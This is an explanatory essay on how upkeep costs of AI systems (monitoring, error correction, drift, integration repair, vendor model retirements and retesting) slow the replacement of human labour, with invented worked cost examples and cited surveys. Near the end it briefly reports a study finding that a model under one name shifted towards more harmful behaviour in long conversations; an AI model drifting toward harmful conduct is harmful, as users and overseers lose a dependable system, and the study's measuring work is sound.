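# Maintenance costs and the pace at which AI replaces labour

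## What do forecasts miss when they count only what AI can do?

Maintenance costs are what a firm pays to keep a machine or program working after installing it. Economists and company leaders disagree about how fast artificial intelligence will bring about labour substitution, which means having machines do work that people were paid to do, measured in hours or pay. Many forecasts start from what AI systems can do, but an employer also has to pay to connect a system to the firm's records and equipment, and then to monitor, correct and update it for as long as it runs. Capability is a decent guide to the pace of job losses if those costs are small, but if they are large, people may keep doing a piece of work for years after a machine could have taken it over.

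### Tasks and exposure

Most research on the subject treats a job as a bundle of tasks. An accounts clerk enters invoices, answers suppliers' questions, chases missing orders and helps close the books at the end of the month, and a machine may be able to do only the first. The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave this approach its standard form in 2003 (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, 2026). Researchers who apply it to the United States usually work from O\*NET, a Labor Department database that describes some 19,000 tasks in about a thousand occupations.

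A researcher can go through such a list and mark what a technology could do. The result is an estimate of exposure, the share of tasks or pay that the technology could technically affect, whatever the cost. Two exposure estimates became famous, and many people read both as forecasts.

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not, with the help of machine-learning researchers. An occupation counted as automatable if state-of-the-art equipment could do every task in it, given enough data. They then trained a statistical classifier on those labels and on nine O\*NET ratings, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to score 702 occupations. Occupations that scored above 0.7 accounted for 47 percent of US employment.

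Frey and Osborne openly left wages, regulation and capital prices, including the price of equipment, out of their estimate. They did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear, and they gave the horizon as "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Five years later, after the 47 percent figure had been widely repeated as a prediction, Osborne and Frey (2018) protested in *Automation and the future of work* that "our study wasn't even a prediction" and that it had not addressed pace. The protest is only partly fair, because in 2013 they had also written that readers could take the probability scale as "a rough timeline", with high-scoring occupations likely to be automated relatively soon.

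Ten years later, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, made a similar estimate for large language models, the text-trained programs behind ChatGPT. They counted a task as exposed if access to such a model would at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality. They graded a task E1 if the model alone would do this, E2 if somebody would first have to build more software on top of it, and E0 if neither would help enough. Their main measure counts an E1 task in full and an E2 task as half. On that measure, about 80 percent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent had at least half.

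Eloundou and colleagues also declined to predict when adoption would come, and they did not separate tasks where AI would help a worker from tasks where it would replace one. Their measure comes closest to counting costs in the half weight it gives E2 tasks, which need added software. The half weight stands for the extra investment this software requires, but it is the same for every E2 task, however much the software costs. Most of the exposure depends on such software, which someone has to build and then maintain. About 15 percent of all tasks qualified with the model alone, and between 47 and 56 percent qualified once the paper included software built around it.

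### The capability-only forecast

A capability-only forecast goes further than an exposure estimate by assuming that job displacement starts as soon as AI can do a task. It leaves out the cost of deploying the system and keeping it running.

In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, gave a clear example of a forecast based on AI's capabilities. He told the *Financial Times* to expect human-level performance on most professional tasks, so that most of the computer work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months" (quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*), which means between February and August 2027. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he based the forecast on the growth of computing power. Suleyman did touch on cost when he said that creating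 a new model would become like creating a podcast. That remark concerns the cost of building a system, but employers keep paying for a system after it is built.

In June 2026 Suleyman said that he had used the word "tasks" and critics had heard "jobs", according to CXM's *Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction*. The distinction is real, since a job can remain after several of its tasks disappear. But his correction doesn't address the separate gap between an AI being able to do a task and a firm having handed the task over.

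Other leaders have forecast AI's effect on jobs directly. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That period had not ended when Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's head of economics saw no material rise in US unemployment.

Capability still matters, because a firm cannot hand a task to a system that is unable to do it. Where running a system costs next to nothing, AI may replace workers almost as soon as it can do their tasks. But forecasters who count only capability assume this instead of checking it. Svanberg, Li and colleagues argue in *Beyond AI Exposure* that exposure measures cannot predict the pace of automation, because they measure overall potential but not whether anyone would find it worthwhile to build the system.

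### What upkeep consists of

Upkeep is the recurring part of a system's lifetime cost. It consists of monitoring, correcting errors, retraining or updating, and repairing integrations. For example, an AI system that handles supplier invoices needs all four.

When an invoice arrives by email, an AI system reads the supplier's name, the amount and the tax, matches them against the purchase order and the delivery record, assigns the cost to an account and queues the payment. Before it can do this, somebody has to connect it to the mailbox, the accounting software and the bank. Most of the cost of this integration comes at the start.

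Monitoring means checking whether the system still gets things right. A misplaced decimal point is harder to notice than a crash, because the payment goes through as usual. So every week an employee compares a sample of processed invoices with the originals and looks for oddities, such as two identical payments to one supplier.

Error correction covers the mistakes found during monitoring and the invoices the system could not process. A clerk fixes the entry and, if the payment has already gone out, asks the supplier to return it. A correction can take longer than entering the invoice by hand, because the clerk first has to work out what happened.

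Firms retrain or update AI systems to correct drift, the loss of accuracy that comes when the world or the input data changes after a system is built. For example, a supplier may redesign its forms, a tax rate may change, or the firm may start buying from a country with different paperwork. Svanberg and colleagues include drift in their cost model by adding the cost of fresh data and retraining a fixed number of times a year. A firm that rents a language model from a vendor doesn't have to retrain it, but when the vendor replaces the model, the firm must test whether its old instructions still produce correct entries.

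Integrations need repair when the systems around the AI change. For example, an upgrade to the accounting software might rename a field, or the bank might adopt a new file format. The model still reads invoices as well as it did the day before, but no payments go out until a technician fixes the connection.

The cost of correcting errors rises with the number of invoices. The other three costs depend much less on volume, because a firm with 2,000 invoices a year needs the same link to its bank as a firm with 200,000.

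Human work also needs upkeep. Clerks mistype amounts, need a supervisor and have to learn new tax rules. A fair comparison therefore counts any checking and training that automation eliminates as savings.

### The yearly cost test

Svanberg and colleagues reduce the firm's decision to a rule: automate when AI can do the task and the system costs less than human labour of equal capability. (By their estimate for computer vision, only 23 percent of the pay for exposed tasks passes.) Their full formula adds up the costs over an assumed life of five years and discounts later ones. For a single year, and without the discounting, a simpler version will do. A firm substitutes when

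S / L + U + R < W

S is the one-off cost of setting up the system and L is the number of years the firm expects to use it, so S / L is the set-up cost per year. U is the yearly cost of upkeep, and R is what the firm pays each year to run the model. W is the yearly pay for the work the system takes over. If the firm's own staff do the upkeep, their pay is included in U. Subtracting it from W as well would count the same hours twice.

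In an example with invented numbers, a firm receives 20,000 invoices a year. A clerk needs six minutes for each, or 2,000 hours in total, and each hour costs the firm $30.

| Item (invented figures) | Basis | Dollars per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay saved (W) | 2,000 hours at $30 | 60,000 |
| Usage (R) | 20,000 invoices at 10 cents | 2,000 |
| Set-up (S / L) | $75,000 over 5 years | 15,000 |
| Monitoring | 200 hours at $40 | 8,000 |
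| Error correction | 1 invoice in 10, 15 minutes each, at $30 an hour | 15,000 |
| Updating | flat sum | 12,000 |
| Integration repair | flat sum | 13,000 |
| Total upkeep (U) | | 48,000 |
| Total cost of the system | | 65,000 |

Using the AI would cost the firm $2,000 a year, compared with $60,000 for the labour it would replace. Including set-up raises the AI's yearly cost to $17,000, still well below the cost of labour. Upkeep brings the total to $65,000, so the firm would lose $5,000 a year by switching.

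The result is sensitive to the error rate, as it would be in many real cases. If the system got one invoice in twenty wrong instead of one in ten, error correction would cost $7,500 less, the total would fall to $57,500 and the firm would switch. Capability affects both whether the system can do the work and how much its errors cost to correct, so a better model can lower upkeep even if no one designed it to.

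The test also leaves out some of AI's advantages. An AI system may work at night or handle a sudden doubling of orders, and a firm might pay extra for that. Svanberg and colleagues assume that such advantages are secondary in the short to medium term. The test also shows only where switching to AI would be profitable, not what managers will do, and some will switch in the hope of savings that they never get.

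### Delay, exclusion and a smaller net saving

Upkeep can affect labour substitution in three ways, and people who argue about "slower" automation often run them together.

The first thing these forecasts miss is delay. In the example, fixed costs (set-up, monitoring, updating and integration repair) come to $48,000 a year. Automating an invoice saves $3.00 in pay and costs 85 cents in usage and corrections, a net saving of $2.15, or $43,000 a year for 20,000 invoices. If the fixed costs fall by a tenth every year, they still exceed the saving by $200 after one year, and the firm switches after two. A forecast based only on capability would have correctly predicted the switch, but two years too early.

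Frey and Osborne expected wages and capital prices to affect the timeline of computerisation. But because labour is the scarce factor, they expected wages to rise relative to the price of machines, making computerisation increasingly profitable. Eloundou and colleagues add that it could come sooner because language models may help build the software that surrounds them, and users may learn when they can trust the output without checking it.

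A firm with too little work cannot recover the cost of an AI system. If the system saves $2.15 an invoice, a firm needs about 22,300 invoices a year to cover $48,000 in annual fixed costs. Svanberg and colleagues call this threshold the minimum viable scale, the volume of work above which the system is cheaper per task than human labour. A firm with 5,000 invoices would recover only $10,750 a year, and if fixed costs fell by a tenth a year, it would wait fifteen years to break even. They give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, who spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system could save at most $14,000 a year in pay, far less than it would cost to develop, deploy and maintain.

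Whether firms are excluded permanently or only delayed for a very long time depends on whether the fixed costs keep falling and who pays them. A vendor that runs one invoice service for a thousand small firms can spread much of the cost of updating across all of them, so even firms far below the threshold may switch. In a ten-year forecast, a firm that would need fifteen years to switch still counts as excluded.

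Maintenance reduces the net saving in labour only at firms that do switch to AI. A firm with 40,000 invoices, for example, saves $120,000 in pay and spends $82,000 on the system, so it comes out $38,000 ahead. Its clerks work 4,000 fewer hours, but someone now spends 1,000 hours a year on corrections and 200 on monitoring. The net reduction is therefore 2,800 hours, and smaller still once the technicians who do the updates and repairs are counted. Some of those technicians may work for a vendor in another industry, so a count of the firm's own staff would not include them.

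Li and colleagues also arrive at a smaller saving, but for a different reason. They argue that because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, the cheapest choice is often partial automation, in which the AI does part of a task and people do the rest. They expect this to last in many tasks even in the long run. The people in their model do old work that the firm never handed over, whereas the 1,200 hours in the invoice example are new work that the system created. A forecaster who subtracts only the clerks' lost hours will overstate the fall in paid work, even if they predict the date of adoption exactly.

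## How much of a software system's lifetime cost is maintenance?

The firm's decision in the invoice example depended on a yearly upkeep of $48,000, which was an invented number. Ordinary software is the obvious place to look for a realistic one, because firms have been paying to maintain it for more than half a century. People usually say that maintenance makes up 60 to 90 percent of a system's lifetime cost. Minkiewicz, in *Lessons Learned from the ISBSG Maintenance & Support Dataset*, puts the general belief at 65 to 85 percent of total ownership cost, and adds that very few studies examine the subject. If the belief is right, a forecaster who counts only the cost of building AI systems leaves out most of their lifetime cost.

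### The surveys behind the claim

Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins (1978), in *Characteristics of application software maintenance*, sent a questionnaire to 120 organisations and received 69 replies. They mention estimates that maintenance takes as much as 75 to 80 percent of programming resources, but they call these rough, and their own figure was much lower. The managers who replied put 48.0 percent of annual labour hours into maintenance and enhancement and 46.1 percent into new development. (The percentages appear in GAO's *Federal Agencies' Maintenance of Computer Programs* (1981); GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, audits federal spending for the US Congress.)

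Lientz and Swanson then surveyed 487 organisations for a book published in 1980, and maintenance again took about half of staff time. Later writers often confuse the two surveys. Jim Bird, who works in software development, found four different versions of the results and bought the book to check. He describes what he found in it in DZone's *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance*.

Both surveys sort maintenance into three kinds of work. Corrective maintenance means emergency fixes and routine debugging. Adaptive maintenance keeps a program working when its data, files, hardware or system software change, so it includes repairs to integrations. Perfective maintenance covers enhancements users ask for, better documentation and recoding for speed.

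| Share of maintenance effort (percent) | 69 organisations | 487 organisations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrective | 17.4 | 21.7 |
| Adaptive | 18.2 | 23.6 |
| Perfective | 60.3 | 51.3 |
| Other | 4.1 | 3.4 |

Repair was a minority of the work called maintenance. In the larger survey, enhancements for customers made up 41.8 percent of that work, nearly twice as much as bug fixing. An enhancement lets a program do something it couldn't do before, so it is more like buying extra machinery than keeping existing machinery running. Upkeep corresponds roughly to the corrective and adaptive rows, which together make up 45 percent of maintenance, or about 22 percent of all staff time in the 487 organisations.

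GAO found similar results at federal computer centres in 1981, but its exact figures are unreliable. Maintenance took an average of 52.9 percent of programmers' and analysts' time according to 352 questionnaires, but 66.1 percent at the 15 sites that GAO's staff visited. GAO attributed the gap to differing definitions, since some agencies counted changes requested by users as development. Only one of the 15 sites had formally defined maintenance the way GAO did, and none had an accounting system that recorded maintenance costs. Modifications made up 61 percent of maintenance at these sites, and removing defects about 20 percent.

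Schach, Jin and colleagues (2003), in *Determining the Distribution of Maintenance Categories*, doubt that the managers in the 1978 survey knew how their staff divided their time. Only 49.3 percent of the managers said they had based their answer on reasonably accurate data, and 8.7 percent said they had no data. Schach and colleagues instead examined the change histories of three products: a commercial real-time program, the core of the Linux operating system and the GCC compilers. They classified 53 to 57 percent of the changes as corrective, over three times the share in the survey.

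Schach and colleagues counted changes, though, whereas the managers had estimated time. Schach's team replies that a fix takes about 1.8 times the effort of a perfective change of comparable size, so measuring effort would only widen the gap. But a new feature may be far larger than a bug fix, and the 1.8 ratio doesn't cover that case. Operating systems and compilers are also very different from the business programs that Lientz and Swanson asked about. If the higher share did hold for business software, fixing faults alone would take about 27 percent of staff time, and the estimate of 22 percent for upkeep would be much too low.

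### Shares of different things

Later estimates are well above half, partly because they measure maintenance as a share of a different total. *Software Maintenance Costs* (Koskinen, 2015) lists eight of these estimates with their definitions.

| Year of source | Maintenance share | Share of what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1979 | 67% | Total software costs |
| 1981 | Over 50% | Staff time (the 487 organisations) |
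| 1984 | 65–75% | Available software engineering effort |
| 1988, 1990 | 60–70% | Operating budget for management information systems |
| 1993 | 75% | Information systems budget, Fortune 1000 companies |
| 1990, 2000 | Over 90% | Total software costs, counting "evolution" as maintenance |

Figures based on staff time exclude machines and licences. Those based on operating budgets may exclude capital spent on new systems, which would raise the maintenance share. The figures above 90 percent count a system's evolution as maintenance, including features added after the first release. Only the rows for total software costs could be lifetime shares, and their definitions leave unclear whether they cover a system's costs until retirement or only one year's spending.

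A single survey can support both a low and a high figure for maintenance, depending on whether work other than maintenance and development is counted. Veld and Krogstie (2019), in *Information Systems Development and Evolution*, report how IT departments in some 270 Norwegian organisations divided their work in 2013. Maintenance took 41 percent, development 17 percent, and other work, mainly running the systems and helping users, 43 percent. If the other work is excluded, maintenance takes 73 percent. In Lientz and Swanson's larger survey, other work was only 8 percent of the total, so excluding it made little difference then.

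Veld and Krogstie also think that the line between development and maintenance is drawn in the wrong place. Of 96 new systems that their respondents were building, 58 were replacements for old ones, and replacements often add little to what users can do. They therefore group replacements with all maintenance except enhancements and call this "application portfolio upkeep". It took up 65 percent of development and maintenance work in 2013, up from 44 percent in 1993. An employer who has handed a clerk's work to a machine also has to keep paying for replacements, because the machine wears out or goes out of date. In the yearly cost test, the cost of replacement belongs in the set-up term, S / L, and a firm that also put it under upkeep would count it twice.

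### Most systems die young

Derek Jones, who collects data on software engineering, accepts in his Shape of Code blog post *Coding agents as developer tool or tool front end?* (2026) that maintenance occupies most of developers' time. But he calls it folklore that firms spend more on maintaining an application than on building it. His earlier post *Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one* (2017) puts the average ratio at about 0.81 for IBM mainframe applications, which makes maintenance 45 percent of the combined cost.

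Jones combined data on costs with data on lifespans, apparently from the same two datasets that a 2012 post on Shape of Code describes. The first, from a doctoral thesis, covers 158 IBM systems, for which the first five years of maintenance took about as much effort on average as development. The second, from a 1991 survey of Japanese companies with mainframes, gives the lifespans of 95 systems. In Jones's best fit, 12 percent of systems disappear each year and half are gone after 5.4 years, but he thinks the data can only place the half-life between four and eight years.

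If most systems are retired that early, most never incur large maintenance costs. Yet Shape of Code estimates that 79 percent of the applications under maintenance at any moment have a ratio above one, 68 percent above two and 51 percent above five. Survivorship explains the difference, since long-lived systems accumulate while short-lived ones are retired before anyone surveys them.

A hypothetical firm builds ten systems a year for 100 each and spends 15 a year maintaining each one in use. It scraps eight of the ten after two years and keeps the other two for twenty. Only the two long-lived systems, one in five of those built, ever cost more to maintain than to build. But after twenty years the firm is running 16 short-lived systems and 40 long-lived ones, so 71 percent of the systems in use are long-lived. Over the lifetimes of all its systems, the firm spends 840 on maintenance for every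 1,000 on development.

Jones's figure has drawn objections, some of them good. One critic knew of mainframe systems still in critical use after several decades. Jones replied on a mailing list, in *Development vs maintenance* (2018), that a lot of software does live long but far more dies early, at least in the one dataset he knew of. He later found a second dataset, a list of 134 discontinued Google services. An analysis of that list, which appears alongside Shape of Code's *Source code has a brief and lonely existence* (2020), puts the services' half-life at about 4.1 years. But the list leaves out services that are still running, such as Gmail, so the true half-life must be longer.

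A reader of the 2017 post suggested that firms abandon some systems because they have become too expensive to maintain, and that a rewrite should count as maintenance of the original. Jones replied that in his experience companies are willing to spend a lot of money on such systems. The Norwegian evidence supports the reader, because IT managers ranked the maintenance burden second among their reasons for replacing a system, just behind the need to integrate systems.

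The averaging method probably lowers the 0.81 as well. Jones insists on the harmonic mean for ratios, which gives low values more weight. Suppose two systems each cost 100 to build, and one needs 25 of maintenance over its life and the other 400. The harmonic mean of their maintenance-to-development ratios is 0.47, but their owner has spent 425 on maintenance and 200 on development, a ratio of about 2.1. So 0.81 may describe a typical system fairly but still understate what a firm with many systems pays for maintenance relative to development.

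The upkeep of systems that survive is more relevant to jobs than the average across all systems. In *Most software dies young*, Kelly worried at first that Jones's finding undercut his own advice, then recalled that he had always claimed that successful software lives. When a firm abandons a system after two years, the work goes back to people or moves to another system with its own set-up costs. Workers lose a task permanently only if the system, or a series of successors, lasts. Forecasts of lasting displacement should therefore assume more maintenance per system than Jones's average implies.

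### How the share grows with age

If a system costs d to develop and m a year to maintain, then after y years maintenance makes up

m × y / (d + m × y)

of the total. With development at 100 and upkeep at 15 a year, that is 75 out of 175 after five years, or 43 percent, and 300 out of 400 after twenty, or 75 percent. The system would have to run for sixty years to reach 90 percent.

The formula shares Jones's assumption that maintenance costs the same every year. Jones considers this the weakness of his analysis. He finds it easy to imagine costs falling over time, but has no data on whether they do. Costs could also rise. Lientz and Swanson (1981), in *Problems in application software maintenance*, found that problems of product quality and programmer effectiveness were greater for older and larger systems. The assumption matters little early in a system's life but a great deal later.

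| Years in use | Upkeep falls 10% a year | Upkeep constant | Upkeep rises 10% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 38% | 43% | 48% |
| 10 | 49% | 60% | 71% |
| 20 | 57% | 75% | 90% |

(Development costs 100 and first-year upkeep 15 in every column.)

The maintenance shares in this table cover nearly the whole range of published claims, even though the system's starting costs are the same throughout. A high share can also go with a lower annual cost. With constant upkeep, the system costs 35 a year if it lasts five years (20 for development and 15 for upkeep) but only 20 a year if it lasts twenty. The twenty-year system, with a maintenance share of 75 percent, is therefore much more likely to undercut a worker's pay.

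### The federal budget

The US government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and agencies have typically reported that about 80 percent goes to operating and maintaining what they already have, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2025).

The 80 percent is a share of one year's budget, so it depends on how much the government is building that year. Take an agency with twenty systems that each need 15 a year. If it also builds two new ones a year for 100 each, maintenance is 60 percent of its budget. If it builds only one, the share rises to 75 percent, although no system has become more expensive to maintain. Federal spending on development and modernisation did fall, by $7.3 billion between fiscal years 2010 and 2017, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO: Agencies Should Review Legacy IT O&M Investments*. The 80 percent also includes the cost of running the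 systems, which the yearly cost test counts separately as R. And much of the money goes to systems that have stayed in use for a long time. The eleven that GAO considers most in need of modernisation were between 23 and 60 years old.

Congress set up the Technology Modernization Fund in 2017 partly to save on the upkeep of old systems. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) reports that about $1.03 billion was invested in 68 projects. Agencies expected 24 of these to save $1.06 billion in total, and by June 2025 those 24 had saved $13.5 million. GAO doesn't treat the shortfall as a failure, because the projects that account for 98 percent of the expected savings were not due to deliver them in full until fiscal year 2027 or later. Another 37 projects had other aims, such as better security.

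The completed projects are better evidence, though there are few of them. Of six that GAO could assess, two met their savings targets or were on track to, and four were not. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had expected to save $48 million by moving off an old mainframe. Its yearly costs fell after the move, but the migration and transition cost more than planned, and officials told GAO in March 2026 that the project would save nothing against the original baseline. The Department of Veterans Affairs cut the savings forecast for an unfinished project from $210 million to $35 million, because the first estimate had left out licences it would still have to pay for. Both departments misjudged the costs around the new system, and a firm that replaces clerks with AI is likely to misjudge the same kind of costs.

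### What carries over to AI

The same arithmetic applies to AI systems. A forecaster needs to know the annual upkeep in dollars and the system's expected lifespan. A percentage is of little use without the total it refers to. Enhancements also need to be counted separately. If a firm pays to extend its invoice system to expense claims, the extension saves additional labour, so its cost should not be counted against the savings on invoices alone.

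The IBM data also give a rough starting value for annual maintenance cost. If five years of maintenance cost about as much as development, one year costs about 20 percent as much, enhancements included. For the invoice system, which cost $75,000 to set up, that comes to $15,000 a year. The example allowed $25,000 for updating and integration repair, which looks high compared with old mainframe software.

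But Lientz, Swanson and those who followed them mostly asked about the time of programmers and other IT staff, not the clerks who check a system's output and correct its mistakes. The clerks' work made up $23,000 of the $48,000 in the example, and the software record is almost no guide to it. A firm also can't use mainframe lifespans to predict how long it will keep an AI system before a better model makes replacement worthwhile. A short life would lower the maintenance share but raise the yearly cost. The 20 percent figure also comes from a period when people wrote and repaired all the code by hand. It could be too high now that AI agents do much of that work, or too low if the code they write is harder to maintain.

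## What upkeep does a deployed AI system need?

An AI system can get worse even when its code hasn't changed, because of drift or, if the firm rents the model, because of decisions by the company that supplies it. Its upkeep therefore includes work that the mainframe programs in those surveys didn't need, since they kept doing the same thing until somebody changed them or the machines they ran on.

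### Technical debt in machine learning

Engineers at Google described much of this work years before ChatGPT. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) wrote that machine-learning systems are fairly quick and cheap to develop and deploy, but difficult and expensive to maintain. They borrowed the term technical debt from software engineering, where it means future work created by shortcuts or faults in working software. Their examples include filtering spam and choosing adverts to show.

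One source of debt is entanglement. A trained model weighs all its inputs together, so a change to one input can alter the influence of all the others. Suppose an invoice model picks the account from the supplier's name, the amount and the currency. If the firm removes the currency and retrains the model, the weights on the name and the amount shift too, and the model may start to assign domestic invoices to the wrong account. The firm therefore has to test everything again, whereas a programmer who deletes a rule from ordinary accounting software can usually work out which invoices it affects.

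Other people may also use the model's output without telling anyone. Sculley and colleagues call such users undeclared consumers. If the purchasing department finds the account codes in a shared file and builds a spending forecast on them, the forecast can fail when the invoice team changes the codes, even if the change is an improvement.

Feedback loops arise when a model influences the data it is later trained on. If clerks correct only the invoices that the model marks as doubtful, its confident mistakes go into the next training set as correct answers. Two separate systems can also affect each other through the outside world. If one chooses the products on a web page and the other chooses the reviews, a change to either alters what customers click on.

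The model may be a small part of a deployed AI system. Sculley and colleagues suggest that a mature system might be at most 5 percent machine-learning code and at least 95 percent "glue code", which moves data in and out of the model. They give these figures as an illustration, not a measurement. If they are roughly right, most of the code needs the same maintenance as any other software, in addition to the work on data and models.

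The paper reports the experience of one company, where dozens or hundreds of models may run at once, and it gives no cost figures. A firm with a single AI system that reads invoices has far fewer systems that could become entangled.

### How accuracy ages

Drift comes in two main kinds. In the first, often called data drift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same, as when a firm starts buying from Poland and receives invoices in layouts that are new to its model. In the second, often called concept drift, the right answer changes. If the finance department moves software subscriptions to a different account, an invoice identical to last month's needs a different code. Some specialists use "concept drift" for both kinds. A firm can detect data drift by monitoring the inputs, but to detect concept drift it needs fresh examples with correct answers.

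Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how often trained models lose accuracy with age. They took 32 datasets from weather records, hospital waiting times, airline delays and share prices, avoiding any with abrupt changes. They paired each dataset with four standard types of model, from a simple regression to a neural network, and simulated 20,000 deployments for each of the 128 pairs. Each time, they picked a random date, trained the model on the previous year's data and tested it on data from some days or months later. They divided the model's error on the later data by its error at the time of training, so a ratio of 2 meant the error had doubled.

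Accuracy declined with age in 91 percent of the pairs. Some models worsened slowly, while others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. For some, the typical error barely changed but the spread of errors widened, so an average would have hidden the problem. On one dataset, a neural network broke down after about a year of accurate predictions, while a regression trained on the same data stayed accurate.

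A fixed model tested on data from an unchanged process would keep the same expected error, so Vela and colleagues go too far in concluding that ageing is separate from drift in the data. Something in the data must have changed, even if the change was too small to notice and hurt only some models. Their finding does still mean that a firm can't tell from the data alone when to retrain. A fixed number of retrainings a year, as in the cost formula of Svanberg and colleagues, would be too many for some of these models and too few for others.

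The 91 percent is also a share of pairs, and it doesn't measure how many of the models became useless. The models were all small and trained to predict one number, so the figure can't be applied to the language models that firms now rent.

Retraining is hard to automate. A firm needs a way to detect when a model needs retraining, a reliable retraining procedure, and a steady supply of recent data with correct answers, which often means paying people to label it. Retraining can also make a model worse, and Vela and colleagues report that hospitals and other high-risk users have mostly avoided automatic retraining for this reason.

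### Renting a general model

A firm that rents a language model leaves the training to the provider. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents, models that carry out a series of steps using software tools. Seventeen of the teams used closed commercial models, and 14 did no further training, known as fine-tuning, of their own. Teams said fine-tuning takes a lot of work and has to be repeated at considerable cost whenever the underlying model changes.

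But the provider also decides how long a model stays available. Requests to a retired model fail, whereas an ordinary software library keeps working for years if the customer keeps the old version. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice. An older version of that page, from about autumn 2024, set a minimum of six months for most models.

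| Model | Date of version | Notice given | Shutdown | Life in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 2 months | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 2 months | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6 months | December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 3 months | January 2027 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 3 months | January 2027 | 29 |

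(The first two are Anthropic's models and the others OpenAI's.)

A firm that wants to use its invoice system for five years would have to change models two to four times at these rates, even if it switched to a newly released model each time. Fine-tuned versions stop working when the model they came from is retired, and from January 2027 OpenAI's existing self-serve customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs. Some customers may be able to keep an old model longer by paying OpenAI for dedicated capacity.

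Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that replaced a retired model and estimated that 82 percent came after the shutdown date. Longer notice seems to help, since only 13 percent were late when OpenAI gave a year's warning that it would close one of its interfaces. Projects that had been through a retirement before were no more likely to switch in time.

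The 82 percent figure overstates how many applications broke. Among the genuine late changes that two coders read, 40 percent were repairs to a live service, and 45 percent were planned changes that mentioned no breakage. Many projects on GitHub have no paying users, so a firm that depends on its invoice system would presumably be more careful than their developers.

Most of the changes were small. Applications that only send a prompt (written instructions for the model) needed a median of 6 added lines. The median was 63 for agents, 155 for applications that search a store of documents, and 693 for those that use fine-tuned models. Kim measured only the code, and a firm may spend far longer checking that the new model does the job than updating it.

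### Retesting after a model change

The firm has to check a new model because it can be better overall and still be worse at particular tasks. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 900 test questions 50 times each. They counted performance on a question as reliably worse if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points between models and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on a test of following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but performance was reliably worse on 8.3 percent of the questions.

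On the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below when small differences in format were allowed. A person reading the answers would hardly notice these format differences, but accounting software that requires dates in one format may reject the entry. Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which the models were often right only some of the time, so performance on routine work probably changes less than in their results.

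*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Tursio moved its search tool, which turns plain-English questions into database queries, from GPT-4-32k to a newer model. It reports that the tool's prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, but only 98 percent on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 percent on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and no longer filled in what the prompts had left unsaid. After the team rewrote the prompts, they passed every test on GPT-4.1. The team also built a set of 110 questions from customers' real queries for use in future migrations.

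Verint, which sells customer-service software, needed to replace Claude 3 Haiku, a model approaching retirement, in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) started with eleven candidates that had passed the company's checks on matters such as privacy, licensing and cost. They dropped two that couldn't keep to the required output format, then compared the rest with the old model on correctness, speed and style. Three people graded 146 answers by hand to check how reliable the automatic scoring was.

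The replacements were cheaper, faster and at least as good as the old model. Rewriting the old prompt brought no clear improvement on one of them. A forced migration can therefore leave a firm better off, and a forecaster who counts only the cost of the work would miss that benefit. But Verint now needs two models instead of one, because the cheaper of the two can't process files. It also sells more than a dozen products that use language models, and Casey and colleagues say that the cycle repeats about every twelve months for every product built on a retiring model.

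A firm can't make these comparisons without a test set, a collection of typical cases with known correct answers. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no formal test set and relied on users' feedback and on trying versions side by side. In regulated fields with no public data, teams spent months collecting and labelling examples. Test sets also need updating because new kinds of cases keep appearing. Vendors may also discontinue the testing software. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tools for shutdown on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move to another product.

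### Changes without notice

A model can also change while its name stays the same, because providers can point some names at a newer version at any time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

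Customers can often avoid this by requesting a fixed, dated version, but that doesn't guarantee identical behaviour. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), one component of a model's bias halved between June and August under a fixed version, while a related one stayed the same. The provider's serving software can also affect the answers.

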